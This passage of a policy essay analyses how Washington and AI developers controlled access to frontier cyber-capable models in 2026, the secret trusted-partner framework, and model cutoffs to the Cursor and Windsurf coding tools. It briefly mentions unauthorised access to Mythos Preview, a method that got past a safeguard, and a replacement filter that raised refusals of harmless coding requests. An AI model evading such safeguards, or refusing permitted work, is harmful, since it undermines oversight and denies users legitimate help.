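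The US government adopted a version of the idea, but for American organisations. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". According to Mayer Brown, the exemption covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's, so a German engineer at an approved US power company could use the model while Germany's cyber agency could not.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99 per cent of the time, but led to more refusals of harmless coding requests.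 Glasswing's foreign members had to wait longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still discussing with the government how to extend access to them.

### What Anthropic decided and what Washington decided

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who made it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 April | Launch Glasswing with American partners | Anthropic |
| April to early May | Oppose access for about 70 more organisations | White House |
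| 2 June | Add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries | Anthropic, after consulting the US government |
| 12 June | Bar foreign nationals from both new models | Commerce Department |
| 12 June | Switch both models off for everyone | Anthropic, to comply |
| 26 June | Let approved US organisations use Mythos 5 again | Commerce Department |
| 30 June | Lift the controls | Commerce Department |
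| By 10 September | Give ENISA Mythos 5 | Anthropic, with Washington's role unclear |

As far as outsiders can tell, Anthropic itself chose to favour American recipients on the first list, but the restriction soon stopped being only the company's policy. By early May the White House had spent several weeks resisting a wider list, arguing that such a model could be misused and that the secure facilities and monitoring needed for more users didn't yet exist. Unauthorised users had got into Mythos Preview soon after its launch, which supports the second reason. But the administration was less cautious about its own use. The National Security Agency, which gathers foreign intelligence, already had the model, and the US Treasury had asked for it.

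European politicians who blamed Anthropic alone in May were therefore at least partly wrong. The June directive doesn't explain most of ENISA's wait, since it was in force for only 18 of the 156 days the agency waited after Glasswing's launch. The Commission confirmed that ENISA had the model 72 days after the controls ended. Anthropic could legally have provided it during that time, but it was still coordinating foreign access with the US government, which had just switched off its best products, so it had good reason to wait for Washington's approval.

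### Has a state that needs permission lost sovereignty?

Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament, argued in May that Europe cannot claim strategic autonomy if Washington decides which models it may see. After the June directive, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for tech sovereignty, called the cutoff "another wake-up call". Others described a US "kill switch". The strongest version of the argument is that a state has lost its sovereignty if it needs a foreign company's permission to defend itself.

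The claim is false if sovereignty means legal authority. No government lost the power to make laws for its own territory, and the EU could still set conditions for selling Claude in the EU. Most people who make the claim seem to mean practical control over defence, which depends on how much a country needs the model and where else it can get a comparable one.

Foreign governments and banks depended on Anthropic only to a limited extent. OpenAI offered the Commission a rival model within five weeks of Glasswing's launch, and outside tests in May suggested it was about as good as Mythos. Governments could also improve their defences without anyone's permission. For example, six of the EU's 27 members had yet to pass national laws implementing NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, according to figures LaCasse cites.

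Dependence on the United States was much greater, because Anthropic and OpenAI answer to the same government. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that two weeks after the directive, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners that Washington had approved. A second American supplier protects a country from one company's refusal but not from an order that covers both. Nobody can switch off a Chinese open-weight model that a country has already downloaded, but such models still lagged well behind in cybersecurity. The clearest evidence of dependence on Washington is Britain's experience. Britain had the best relationship with Anthropic of any European country, but this did not help when it asked the White House for an exemption.

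Washington also kept its influence over access after the directive ended. In his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick warned that they could return if "circumstances change", according to the technology site Noqta. Under the rules Anthropic introduced in October, the US government helps review each applicant for the highest tier of access, which covers attack tests on interbank payment systems. A European bank that wants to use Mythos for such a test must therefore satisfy American officials as well as Anthropic.

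The claim is exaggerated, but European governments did lose control over an important means of defence, mainly to Washington. How much this matters depends on how often the US government is prepared to use its power. Cutting off access hurts a country that wants to export its AI. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, told Axios that the abrupt cutoff showed the administration's export strategy no longer mattered to decision makers (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). That harm may explain why the controls lasted less than three weeks, but it didn't prevent them.

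Building a European equivalent would remove the dependence, but that is a long way off. Semafor reported that France's Mistral, the leading European developer, was raising money at about a fortieth of Anthropic's valuation. Kerry considers full independence impossible for any country, including the United States and China, because each relies on others for some part of the technology. He recommends managed interdependence, in which countries build their own capacity where feasible and cooperate on the rest.

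In *Cut Off*, Leicht proposes a way to make the dependence more mutual. Ordinary software costs almost nothing to supply to one more customer, but each extra user of a frontier model takes up scarce chips, so being a willing buyer gives a country little leverage. Leicht suggests that allies offer American companies cheap energy for data centres in return for a contractual guarantee of access to the best models. If a company broke the guarantee, the host country could cut off power to its data centre, leaving an expensive building idle. If Washington ordered the company to break it, American technology firms would have a strong reason to lobby against the order because they would have billions of dollars at stake.

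This would probably work better against a company than against Washington. The June directive took effect within hours, too fast for lobbying to help. A threat to cut off the power would also be hard to carry out, because the host country's own businesses might rely on other models running in the same building.

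## The US government takes a hand in choosing the recipients

The White House first tried to influence who received a frontier model by telling Anthropic that it disagreed with a plan to expand access to Mythos Preview. In April 2026, Anthropic had proposed letting roughly 70 more organisations use the model, which would have brought the total to about 120, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *White House Opposes Plan to Expand Access to Mythos* (2026).

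Besides misuse, officials feared that Anthropic didn't have enough computing capacity to serve 120 organisations without making the model worse for government users, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. But an Anthropic spokesperson said in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* that "compute is not a constraint" and that the company was discussing with the government how to bring more organisations in.

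Later events mostly support Anthropic's position on capacity. Six weeks after the dispute became public, the company put Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, on general sale. It probably couldn't have done that in June if it had lacked the capacity to serve 70 more organisations in April, unless it had added a lot in between. However, it was considering a huge funding round partly to secure enough chips to run Mythos at scale.

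The government also had a conflict of interest in making the capacity argument. The NSA was already using Mythos Preview, so officials were partly protecting the government's own access when they asked Anthropic to keep other users out. A government that chooses recipients may favour its own agencies, just as a developer may favour its investors.

The White House doesn't appear to have backed its objection with a legal order, but Anthropic had good reasons to listen. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk, a designation usually reserved for foreign adversaries, after Anthropic refused to allow the use of Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The two sides were still fighting in court, and the White House was considering an executive action that would let agencies use Anthropic's models despite the designation. Ignoring the objection would have put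 that action at risk.

On 2 June, after consulting the government, Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations, more than twice the number the White House had opposed adding. President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models the same day.

### A voluntary order, signed at the second attempt

Trump had planned to sign an earlier draft on 21 May, in front of the heads of the leading AI companies. He cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of them were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks had phoned the president that morning. Sacks was reportedly worried that a voluntary review could become a licensing system and slow American companies in their race with China.

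The draft allowed for 90 days of government access before release, and the signed order cut this to 30. The difference matters because developers release models often. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed to a recent three-month period with six releases. At that rate, officials who took the full 90 days over each model would have about six under review at any one time, compared with about two under a 30-day limit.

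The final order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals mostly with the government's own cyber defences. Section 3, on new models, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which a model becomes a covered frontier model. In the same period, they had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could have their models rated, share them with the government and help select trusted partners.

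| Step | Who decides | Time limit in the order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rate the model | Director of the NSA, after consulting other officials | None |
| Give the government access | The developer, voluntarily | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
| Choose the trusted partners | The developer and the government together | None |
| Let the partners use the model | Not stated | None |
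| Release the model to everyone | The developer | None |

Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to "other trusted partners", although many news reports described them as a review before public release. The government therefore gets the model first, the partners second and everyone else later. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long partners can have a model to themselves. In principle, a developer and the government could agree never to release a model more widely.

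If the government took its full 30 days and the partners then had the model for 13 days, as Google's partners had Gemini 4 Argon, everyone else would get it 43 days after the government did. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 after 84 days, so at that pace the general public would wait for about half the time that each model was the newest.

Under the order, early access is meant to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure. Neither aim is a test that a company could pass or fail. Protecting infrastructure would favour power companies and banks, but almost any technology company could argue that giving it access would promote "secure innovation".

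Another section directed CISA to make cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, easier to get for state and local authorities and for infrastructure operators "such as rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities". This could help organisations that Anthropic's first list had missed. A small hospital, for example, would never meet the 100-million-person benchmark that Anthropic used in June.

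Section 3(c), one of two clauses that limit the order's legal force, says the section can't be read as authority for any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. Some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The clause rules out such an approval system. The administration gave up little by including it because, as Just Security notes, the president couldn't lawfully have created a licensing system without a supporting statute, and the order cites none.

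Under the other clause, which is standard in executive orders, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. A company left off a partner list therefore can't sue on the ground that officials violated the order.

In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray expected the voluntary terms to become harder for developers to refuse. Once most large developers take part, a developer that stays out may face informal pressure or look reckless. The firm also predicted a tiered market in which some companies regularly get the most capable models before others.

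### About 20 customers get GPT-5.6

The government influenced a launch before it had finished designing the framework. In late June, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The request came less than two weeks after the Commerce Department banned foreign users from Anthropic's newest models.

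OpenAI announced the model on 26 June in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026). Sol was the flagship of a family that also included Terra, for everyday work, and Luna, the cheapest. About 20 customers got access, and OpenAI did not name any of them at launch.

OpenAI described the government's role differently in public and in private. In its post, it said that the partners' participation had been "shared with the government", which could mean only that it sent officials a list. But the day before, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", The Information reported. The memo is probably more accurate, because Altman had little reason to exaggerate the government's role to his own employees.

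An anonymous source told Axios that the government had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's own results partly support the comparison. On ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. But in OpenAI's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but didn't produce a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI rated Sol below the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

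The request covered more than the dangerous model. OpenAI held back Terra too, although it considered Terra about as capable as GPT-5.5, which was already on sale. Terra and Luna had also improved at exploiting flaws, so officials had some reason to look at them. But keeping Terra from the public for two weeks can't have protected anyone very much when an attacker could buy access to GPT-5.5 at twice Terra's price.

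OpenAI objected to the arrangement in its post, arguing that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from ordinary users, developers, companies, defenders and partners abroad. It had agreed to the preview because it saw this as the quickest route to a broad release. Altman said publicly that the news was bad and that OpenAI had been planning an open launch.

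OpenAI had a commercial reason to object, and it restricts access itself when it considers a model dangerous enough. It complained that the government was deciding case by case, without settled rules, and wanted a "repeatable process" for future models.

During the 13-day preview, CAISI tested the model and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The company launched all three models publicly on 9 July after receiving what it called a green light from the government, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). Altman said the changes OpenAI made during the talks came out of a "collaborative back and forth", and he described the government's technical abilities as "impressive" in Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

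That is weak evidence that officials contributed expertise and didn't just cause a delay. A chief executive who needs the government's goodwill for his next launch is unlikely to call its experts incompetent.

A White House official gave a different account of the decision. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. This is legally correct, since the order contains no power to stop a launch, but it is hard to believe as a description of what happened. OpenAI had changed its plans because officials asked it to, and it had just seen what the government could do to Anthropic.

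The 20 customers probably gained only a little from being first. Fable 5 came back on sale on 1 July, five days into the preview, so for most of the 13 days a company outside the group could buy a strong rival model. The advantage was larger for security work, because Fable routed much of that work to a weaker model. The government was also restricting Mythos 5 at the time, and had just restored access for about 100 approved organisations (Quartz, 2026). So for a few days at the end of June, the government was deciding who could use the newest models of both leading American developers.

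### Gold Eagle and the disputed power to approve partners

In mid-July, the government launched Gold Eagle, the vulnerability clearinghouse that the June order had called for. The White House (2026) described it as a system in which companies and open-source groups report software flaws, and officials help verify them and decide which to repair first. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run it with industry. It was already receiving reports at launch.

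A clearinghouse of this kind, if it received all the reports, could remove duplicates and tell open-source maintainers which bugs to fix first. Glasswing's members had found flaws much faster than volunteers could repair them, and several companies with similar models might easily scan the same code and report the same bug.

CNBC reported on 17 July that officials also wanted to use Gold Eagle to control who gets new models. In ChinaTechNews' repost of the article, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), two people familiar with the matter said that the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models. One person said that the clearinghouse would put the White House in charge of those decisions. According to one person, future launches would require explicit government approval of each partner, which made it unclear whether Glasswing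 and OpenAI's Daybreak would continue.

A White House official again denied that the government approves releases. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* argued that the denial didn't match officials' actions, and concluded that Washington had gained control over the distribution of frontier AI without a law or a regulator.

The claim about Gold Eagle is the weakest part of the CNBC report because it comes from one anonymous source, and the official launch statement doesn't mention access to models. The June order covers the clearinghouse and the selection of trusted partners in separate sections with separate purposes. But the Treasury, the NSA and CISA are involved in both, so the source may have been describing one group of officials doing two jobs.

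The broader claim, that officials were approving partners, is more credible because it fits Altman's memo about GPT-5.6. But Glasswing and Daybreak both continued, and access to both developers' cyber models grew in the following months. Under Anthropic's October application scheme, the US government helps review only the highest tier. If officials ever planned to approve every partner of every powerful model, they seem to have accepted a smaller role.

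CNBC's report came out the same day the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. Sacks called the result "concerning" and blamed American restrictions, writing, "This is how you lose the AI race." He had also opposed the limits on GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

Sacks had a good point about general-purpose models. If a Chinese developer can offer a model nearly as capable within weeks, a government list delays American customers without keeping the capability from anyone for long. His point is weaker for cyber capabilities. The best open-weight models were still six to seven months behind in October, and a delay of a few months could give defenders time to repair their systems.

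### A framework that only invited companies could read

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the deadline at the start of August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House wouldn't disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would begin using it.

On 4 August, White House staff met companies in Washington to go through the framework. Fortune's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller firms attended. Uninvited companies still didn't know what the framework contained. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that nobody could say which organisations would qualify as trusted partners, or whether any foreign government would.

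Officials encouraged companies to send them models as close to public release as possible, rather than early versions, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). This makes sense for testing, since a developer may change a model's abilities and safeguards late in training. But it also means that the developer has a finished product waiting while the government reviews it, so any delay is more expensive and the developer has more reason to agree to what officials ask.

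The order makes the cyber test classified. It does not require the White House to publish the framework or to keep it secret, so the administration itself chose to keep it secret.

Smaller developers complained within days. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) reported that critics feared Washington might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. In September, a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups called for the framework to be published. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) noted that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Nvidia, whose chief executive supports open models, was included, but as one of the richest companies in the world it hardly represents small teams that publish their weights for free.

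The companies that attended gained a practical advantage. A developer that knows how the review works can schedule a launch around it, prepare the evidence officials want and suggest its own customers as trusted partners. One that doesn't may find out late that the government expects a month with its model. An unplanned month without sales could seriously hurt a start-up with little cash.

Companies that wanted to receive models early were just as uncertain. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* called membership of the trusted-partner programme perhaps "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America" and reported confusion about it outside the administration. The law firm A&O Shearman had noted in June that the order gave no criteria for trusted partners. Just Security reports that the firm urged companies to approach the relevant agencies "proactively"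 to position themselves for selection.

That was sensible advice to a client. When a government publishes no criteria, a company can't find out how to qualify, so it will spend its effort getting to know the officials who choose. Large companies already employ people in Washington to do this, but a water utility or a regional hospital usually doesn't.

The White House still hadn't published the framework as of September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

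### The case for letting the government choose

The government has information that no developer has. Intelligence agencies may know which power companies foreign hackers have already broken into, or which software an enemy is studying, while Anthropic could only estimate how many people an attack on each applicant might harm. Officials can also run the same classified test on several developers' models, whereas each developer knows its rivals' models only from the outside.

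A government can also consider organizations of little commercial interest to a developer. Neither developer's first list of named recipients included hospitals or water companies. The June order named rural hospitals and local utilities from the start, though it left CISA to decide what help they would get.

Another argument for a government role is democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, Congress can investigate an agency, and courts can strike down an unlawful order, but the public did not elect Anthropic's chief executive. Even OpenAI accepts part of this argument. It planned to push for mandatory evaluations of advanced models, and one of its executives told Politico that no single lab should make such decisions unilaterally. Just Security suggests that large developers may also want to share control with the state because doing so gives them legitimacy and protection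 from smaller competitors.

The legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the draft order in May, though they acknowledged that it would let officials "pick winners and losers". They thought the security threat justified giving officials that power. They also argued that without an order the government would still be involved, but through private conversations and on terms that changed from case to case.

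Events in the spring and summer of 2026 largely bore them out. White House officials objected to Anthropic's list in April without any formal process, and in June they approved OpenAI's customers before the framework existed. A settled procedure would have been better in both cases, but one that outsiders can't read protects them little more than an informal phone call does.

### Objections to secret selection

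Some secrecy is easy to defend. If the NSA published its cyber test, developers could train their models to do well or badly on it, and attackers might learn something from the questions. The list of trusted partners may also be sensitive, because a thief could use it to find targets with access to a powerful model.

Neither reason applies to the rules for choosing the partners. A statement that the government gives priority to, say, regional power grids and payment systems would not help attackers, who already know these are important. A company could use it to see whether it had a case, and Congress could check whether officials had followed their own rules. Ropes & Gray points out that the criteria for covered models will also not go through the public comment usual for federal standards, and that a developer may not know in advance whether its model will qualify.

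The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, goes further in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), arguing that a programme isn't voluntary when the government has just punished a company outside it. It sees the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer, and says OpenAI understood the threat when it agreed to limit GPT-5.6.

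This is persuasive about the pressure on OpenAI, but "licensing system" is a slight overstatement. A licence is a permission that a company must have, and in July the White House insisted that no such permission existed. A developer could in theory have tested that by launching anyway, but none is known to have tried, and after the events of June doing so would have been very risky.

The Center's main worry is favouritism. It imagines officials secretly making the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election while refusing the Democratic National Committee, or holding back one developer's model while a competitor in which the president's family has invested goes ahead. The Center presents no evidence that anything like this has happened, but argues that under the present rules nobody outside would find out if it did.

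The treatment of Anthropic is the closest thing to a real example. The administration objected to the longer list of Mythos recipients while it was fighting the company over military uses of Claude, and later forced the company's best models off the market. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, sees Anthropic as having been singled out to show what the US government can do.

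Some evidence also weighs against deliberate punishment. Officials restricted OpenAI's model as well, though OpenAI was on better terms with the administration. Anthropic got its products back within three weeks, and the government kept working with it. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Either a grudge or an emergency over a broken safeguard could explain the harsher treatment of Anthropic, and the government has published too little to show which explanation is right.

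Opponents of regulation on the right had a separate objection, largely unrelated to fairness, that any government role slows American companies down. That objection explains why the administration strongly insisted that it doesn't approve anything.

### Who answers for a refusal

An organisation that is denied a model needs to know who refused it and why, and it needs somewhere else to go. Government selection is worse on these points than even Anthropic's first list.

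| | Glasswing, April 2026 | GPT-5.6 preview, June 2026 | Trusted-partner framework, August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chose | Anthropic | OpenAI, with customer-by-customer government approval | Developer and government together |
| Published rule | A general description | None | None |
| Recipients named | 11 of more than 50 | None of about 20 at launch | Not known who would qualify |
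| Option for those left out | Apply to OpenAI | Wait 13 days or use a rival's model | Depends on how many developers follow the same list |

Anthropic accepted that the choice was its own, so people who disliked the list knew whom to blame. With GPT-5.6, by contrast, OpenAI said that it had limited access at the government's request, while the White House said that the decision rested with the company. Each could refer a rejected customer's complaint to the other. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that officials were deciding "company by company" with "No law. No process. No oversight," according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). She wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier models in public.

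Government selection could also take away the best protection excluded organisations have had, a second supplier. OpenAI was that second supplier for Zscaler in April. If the same officials help select partners for every American developer, all the developers could refuse a company at once because those officials distrust it. Developers would have less influence over applicants, but the government would have more than any single developer had before.

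Elections alone don't make the government accountable for its choice of recipients, because voters judge a president on hundreds of issues and haven't seen the list of recipients. Congress can demand to see it, and several senators wrote to the administration in the summer asking about the framework. Unless officials answer such requests, moving the choice from a company to the government makes that choice accountable mainly in theory.

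Anthropic's October application scheme shows that the government can take part more openly. Applicants for the highest tier know in advance what they must show and that officials will help review them. The joint review also covers only the most dangerous uses, where the government's knowledge is most relevant.

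## Cursor and Windsurf: withholding models from a rival's company

Outside cybersecurity, AI developers still choose their customers without government involvement, and some of those customers are also competitors. Cursor and Windsurf are coding tools that let programmers use models from several developers. Their makers pay for access to the models through APIs, and the tools compete with the developers' own, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. OpenAI withheld a new model from Cursor after one of OpenAI's rivals bought Cursor, and Anthropic cut Windsurf's access when one of Anthropic's rivals was reportedly about to buy Windsurf.

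### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

In June 2026, SpaceX agreed to buy Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, for $60 billion in shares. SpaceX had already absorbed xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which developed the Grok models. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX wanted a coding tool that could compete with Codex and Claude Code. The purchase closed on 14 August.

Two weeks later, on 28 August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explained that the company couldn't be confident SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service. After Musk bought Twitter, which is now part of SpaceX, Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI. Musk had also admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. It did so by training Grok on the outputs of OpenAI's models, according to IDC's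 *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026). Nobody accused Cursor of misusing the models.

OpenAI could cancel its contract with Cursor because the contract had a change-of-control clause, which lets one party end the agreement if someone else takes over the other. Such clauses are reasonable because a supplier that agrees to deal with a start-up hasn't agreed to deal with whoever buys it. OpenAI had a limited time after the takeover to use the clause. It gave the longest notice the contract allowed, 76 days, but would not supply any future models during that period, including its next one, Astra.

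Musk replied, "I couldn't care less." Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor who had become a SpaceX executive, was more conciliatory and said the company was talking to OpenAI about a solution. He also said OpenAI accounted for only about 5 per cent of Cursor's user traffic, which many people on social media didn't believe. Hours after the notice, Anthropic said it would add computing capacity for Claude in Cursor, Shah and Kalia reported in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

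The cutoff never took place. According to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. SpaceX had renamed Cursor "Grok Build" that week, and the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. The agreement also strengthens the protections on how SpaceX may use OpenAI's models and their outputs.

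Cursor therefore kept its existing OpenAI models throughout and mainly missed early use of GPT-6 Astra. ENISA had Astra by 10 September, so Cursor probably waited nearly 12 weeks longer than OpenAI's first outside users. At the pace of recent releases, that put it about one model behind.

OpenAI's fear of copying was reasonable. A busy coding tool produces a huge number of model outputs, including corrections and code reviews, which would be valuable training data for Grok. The new agreement suggests that stricter terms and technical controls could reduce much of this risk. But OpenAI also had a commercial motive. IDC expected the withdrawal to strengthen Codex by removing a leading rival that offered the same models. The quick reversal makes the notice look more like a way to get better terms than a serious attempt to shut Cursor out.

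### Anthropic's cut to Windsurf

Windsurf was much smaller, with annualised revenue of about $100 million in April 2025. OpenAI was in talks that month to buy it for $3 billion, and in early May the press reported that they had a deal. When Anthropic launched Claude 4 later that month, Windsurf didn't get direct access, although Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Devin seemed to have it from the first day, according to The American Bazaar.

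In early June, Anthropic also cut nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for the older Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Windsurf, which Cognition later acquired, said in its *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025) that it had less than a week's notice and had been willing to pay for the capacity. It bought some from other companies that host Claude, but not enough to meet demand, so it removed the models from its free plan and discounted Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a substitute.

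An Anthropic spokesperson first attributed the decision to "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was more direct, saying "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also mentioned limited computing capacity.

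The timing supports Kaplan's first reason. OpenAI's purchase fell through, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, and news broke on 14 July that Cognition was buying the rest of the company. By 16 July, Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic is unlikely to have solved a chip shortage in two days, so the change of buyer probably mattered more.

Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) pointed out that Anthropic had acted before either OpenAI or Windsurf confirmed the purchase. The purchase never took place. OpenAI at least waited until SpaceX owned Cursor. If the supplier has no other right to cancel, a change-of-control clause can protect a customer from losing access over a rumour, because only an actual change of control triggers it.

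| | Windsurf, 2025 | Cursor, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who withheld models | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Rival involved | OpenAI, as reported buyer | SpaceX, as owner |
| Notice | Less than a week | 76 days, later extended |
| Main reason given | Not wanting to supply a competitor | Past breaches by Musk's companies |
| New model delayed | Claude 4 | Astra |
| Existing models | Anthropic cut most direct capacity | OpenAI kept supplying them |
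| How it ended | Access after a different buyer appeared | New contract with stricter terms |

Anthropic hasn't applied Kaplan's reasoning consistently. In January 2026, it reportedly curbed xAI's use of Claude through Cursor (Ramzanali and Rajan, *AI Neutrality*, 2026). Seven months later, xAI's parent company, SpaceX, owned Cursor outright, and Anthropic offered it more capacity. IDC suggests that Anthropic made an exception because it needed SpaceX's computing power. If so, a developer may overlook rivalry when the rival has something it needs, and a start-up like Windsurf has little like that to offer.

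A developer's investment in a company doesn't guarantee that company access either. OpenAI's start-up fund led an $8 million funding round for Anysphere in 2023, and OpenAI had worked with Cursor for nearly four years before giving notice.

### What exclusion costs, with and without other suppliers

Programmers could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor after a cutoff by entering their own API keys, the codes that let OpenAI bill them directly. Windsurf's users had the same option for Claude. This workaround reduces the harm, but customers have to manage a second account and pay standard API prices. IDC notes that Cursor itself would still have lost the ability to select the models, bill for them and route requests to them.

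A coding tool's losses depend on how much of its use relied on the missing models and how many of the affected customers leave instead of switching to another model inside the tool. For a tool with $100 million in annual revenue, about the size of Windsurf in 2025:

| Who refuses to supply | Share of use affected | Affected customers who leave | Annual revenue lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A minor supplier | 5% | 25% | $1.25 million |
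| The leading supplier | 40% | 25% | $10 million |
| The three largest suppliers | 86% | 75% | $64.5 million |

The first share is Truell's figure for OpenAI's models in Cursor. The other two come from Ramzanali and Rajan, who report that Anthropic received 40 per cent of business spending on model APIs in 2025 and that the three largest models had 86 per cent of the AI coding market. The proportions of customers who leave are guesses, and the last is higher because the tool would no longer offer any leading model.

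By this estimate, losing a minor supplier would be a nuisance, while losing all three would destroy most of the business. The tool could fall back on open-weight models, which were about three months behind the best closed ones in December 2026. These might be good enough for routine work, but customers could get the newest models from the tool's competitors. SpaceX could also fall back on Grok, which had gained meaningful use in Cursor by the time of OpenAI's notice. Independent start-ups usually have no comparable model of their own.

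Traffic figures probably understate what Cursor stood to lose, because they cover the models people were already using. A customer who chose Claude in August might have wanted Astra in October if it was better at coding. People also use Cursor partly because it lets them try each new model without changing tools.

The developers are unlikely to all refuse at once, since each can gain the business another gives up, as Anthropic did within hours of OpenAI's notice. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell their own coding tools, so each has a motive to hold back an independent tool that becomes too successful. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* describes Cursor as one of Anthropic's best customers before Claude Code began competing with it. Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code now have roughly equal shares of the market, totalling over 70 per cent.

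A developer can also put a customer at a disadvantage without cutting it off, by answering its requests more slowly or giving it new models a few weeks late. Both are harder to prove than a cutoff, and the developer can easily blame a late model on a chip shortage.

### US law: Aspen Skiing and Trinko

Section 2 of the US Sherman Act forbids monopolisation, but a refusal to supply can violate it only in unusual circumstances, which two Supreme Court decisions largely define.

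In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), a company owned three of the four ski areas in Aspen, Colorado. For years it sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, Aspen Highlands, but then it ended the arrangement and wouldn't sell Highlands its lift tickets even at full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the company. It had given up sales and its customers' goodwill, apparently hoping to gain later from having a weaker rival.

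In *Trinko* (2004), a law firm sued the telephone company Verizon for giving poor service to competitors that needed its network. The Court rejected the claim. Verizon shared its network with those competitors only because telecoms law required it to, and regulators were already enforcing that duty. It also didn't sell the services in question to the public. The Court said *Aspen Skiing* was at or near the limit of what section 2 covers.

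Suppose that OpenAI puts a new model into Codex in January and lets Cursor have it in April.

| | *Aspen Skiing* | *Trinko* | Codex gets the model first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier dealings | Voluntary, for years | Required by law | Voluntary sales of older models |
| On sale to others? | Yes, to any skier | No | Not before April, or only to Cursor's competitors |
| Profit given up | Ticket sales | None shown | API sales, if OpenAI has spare chips |
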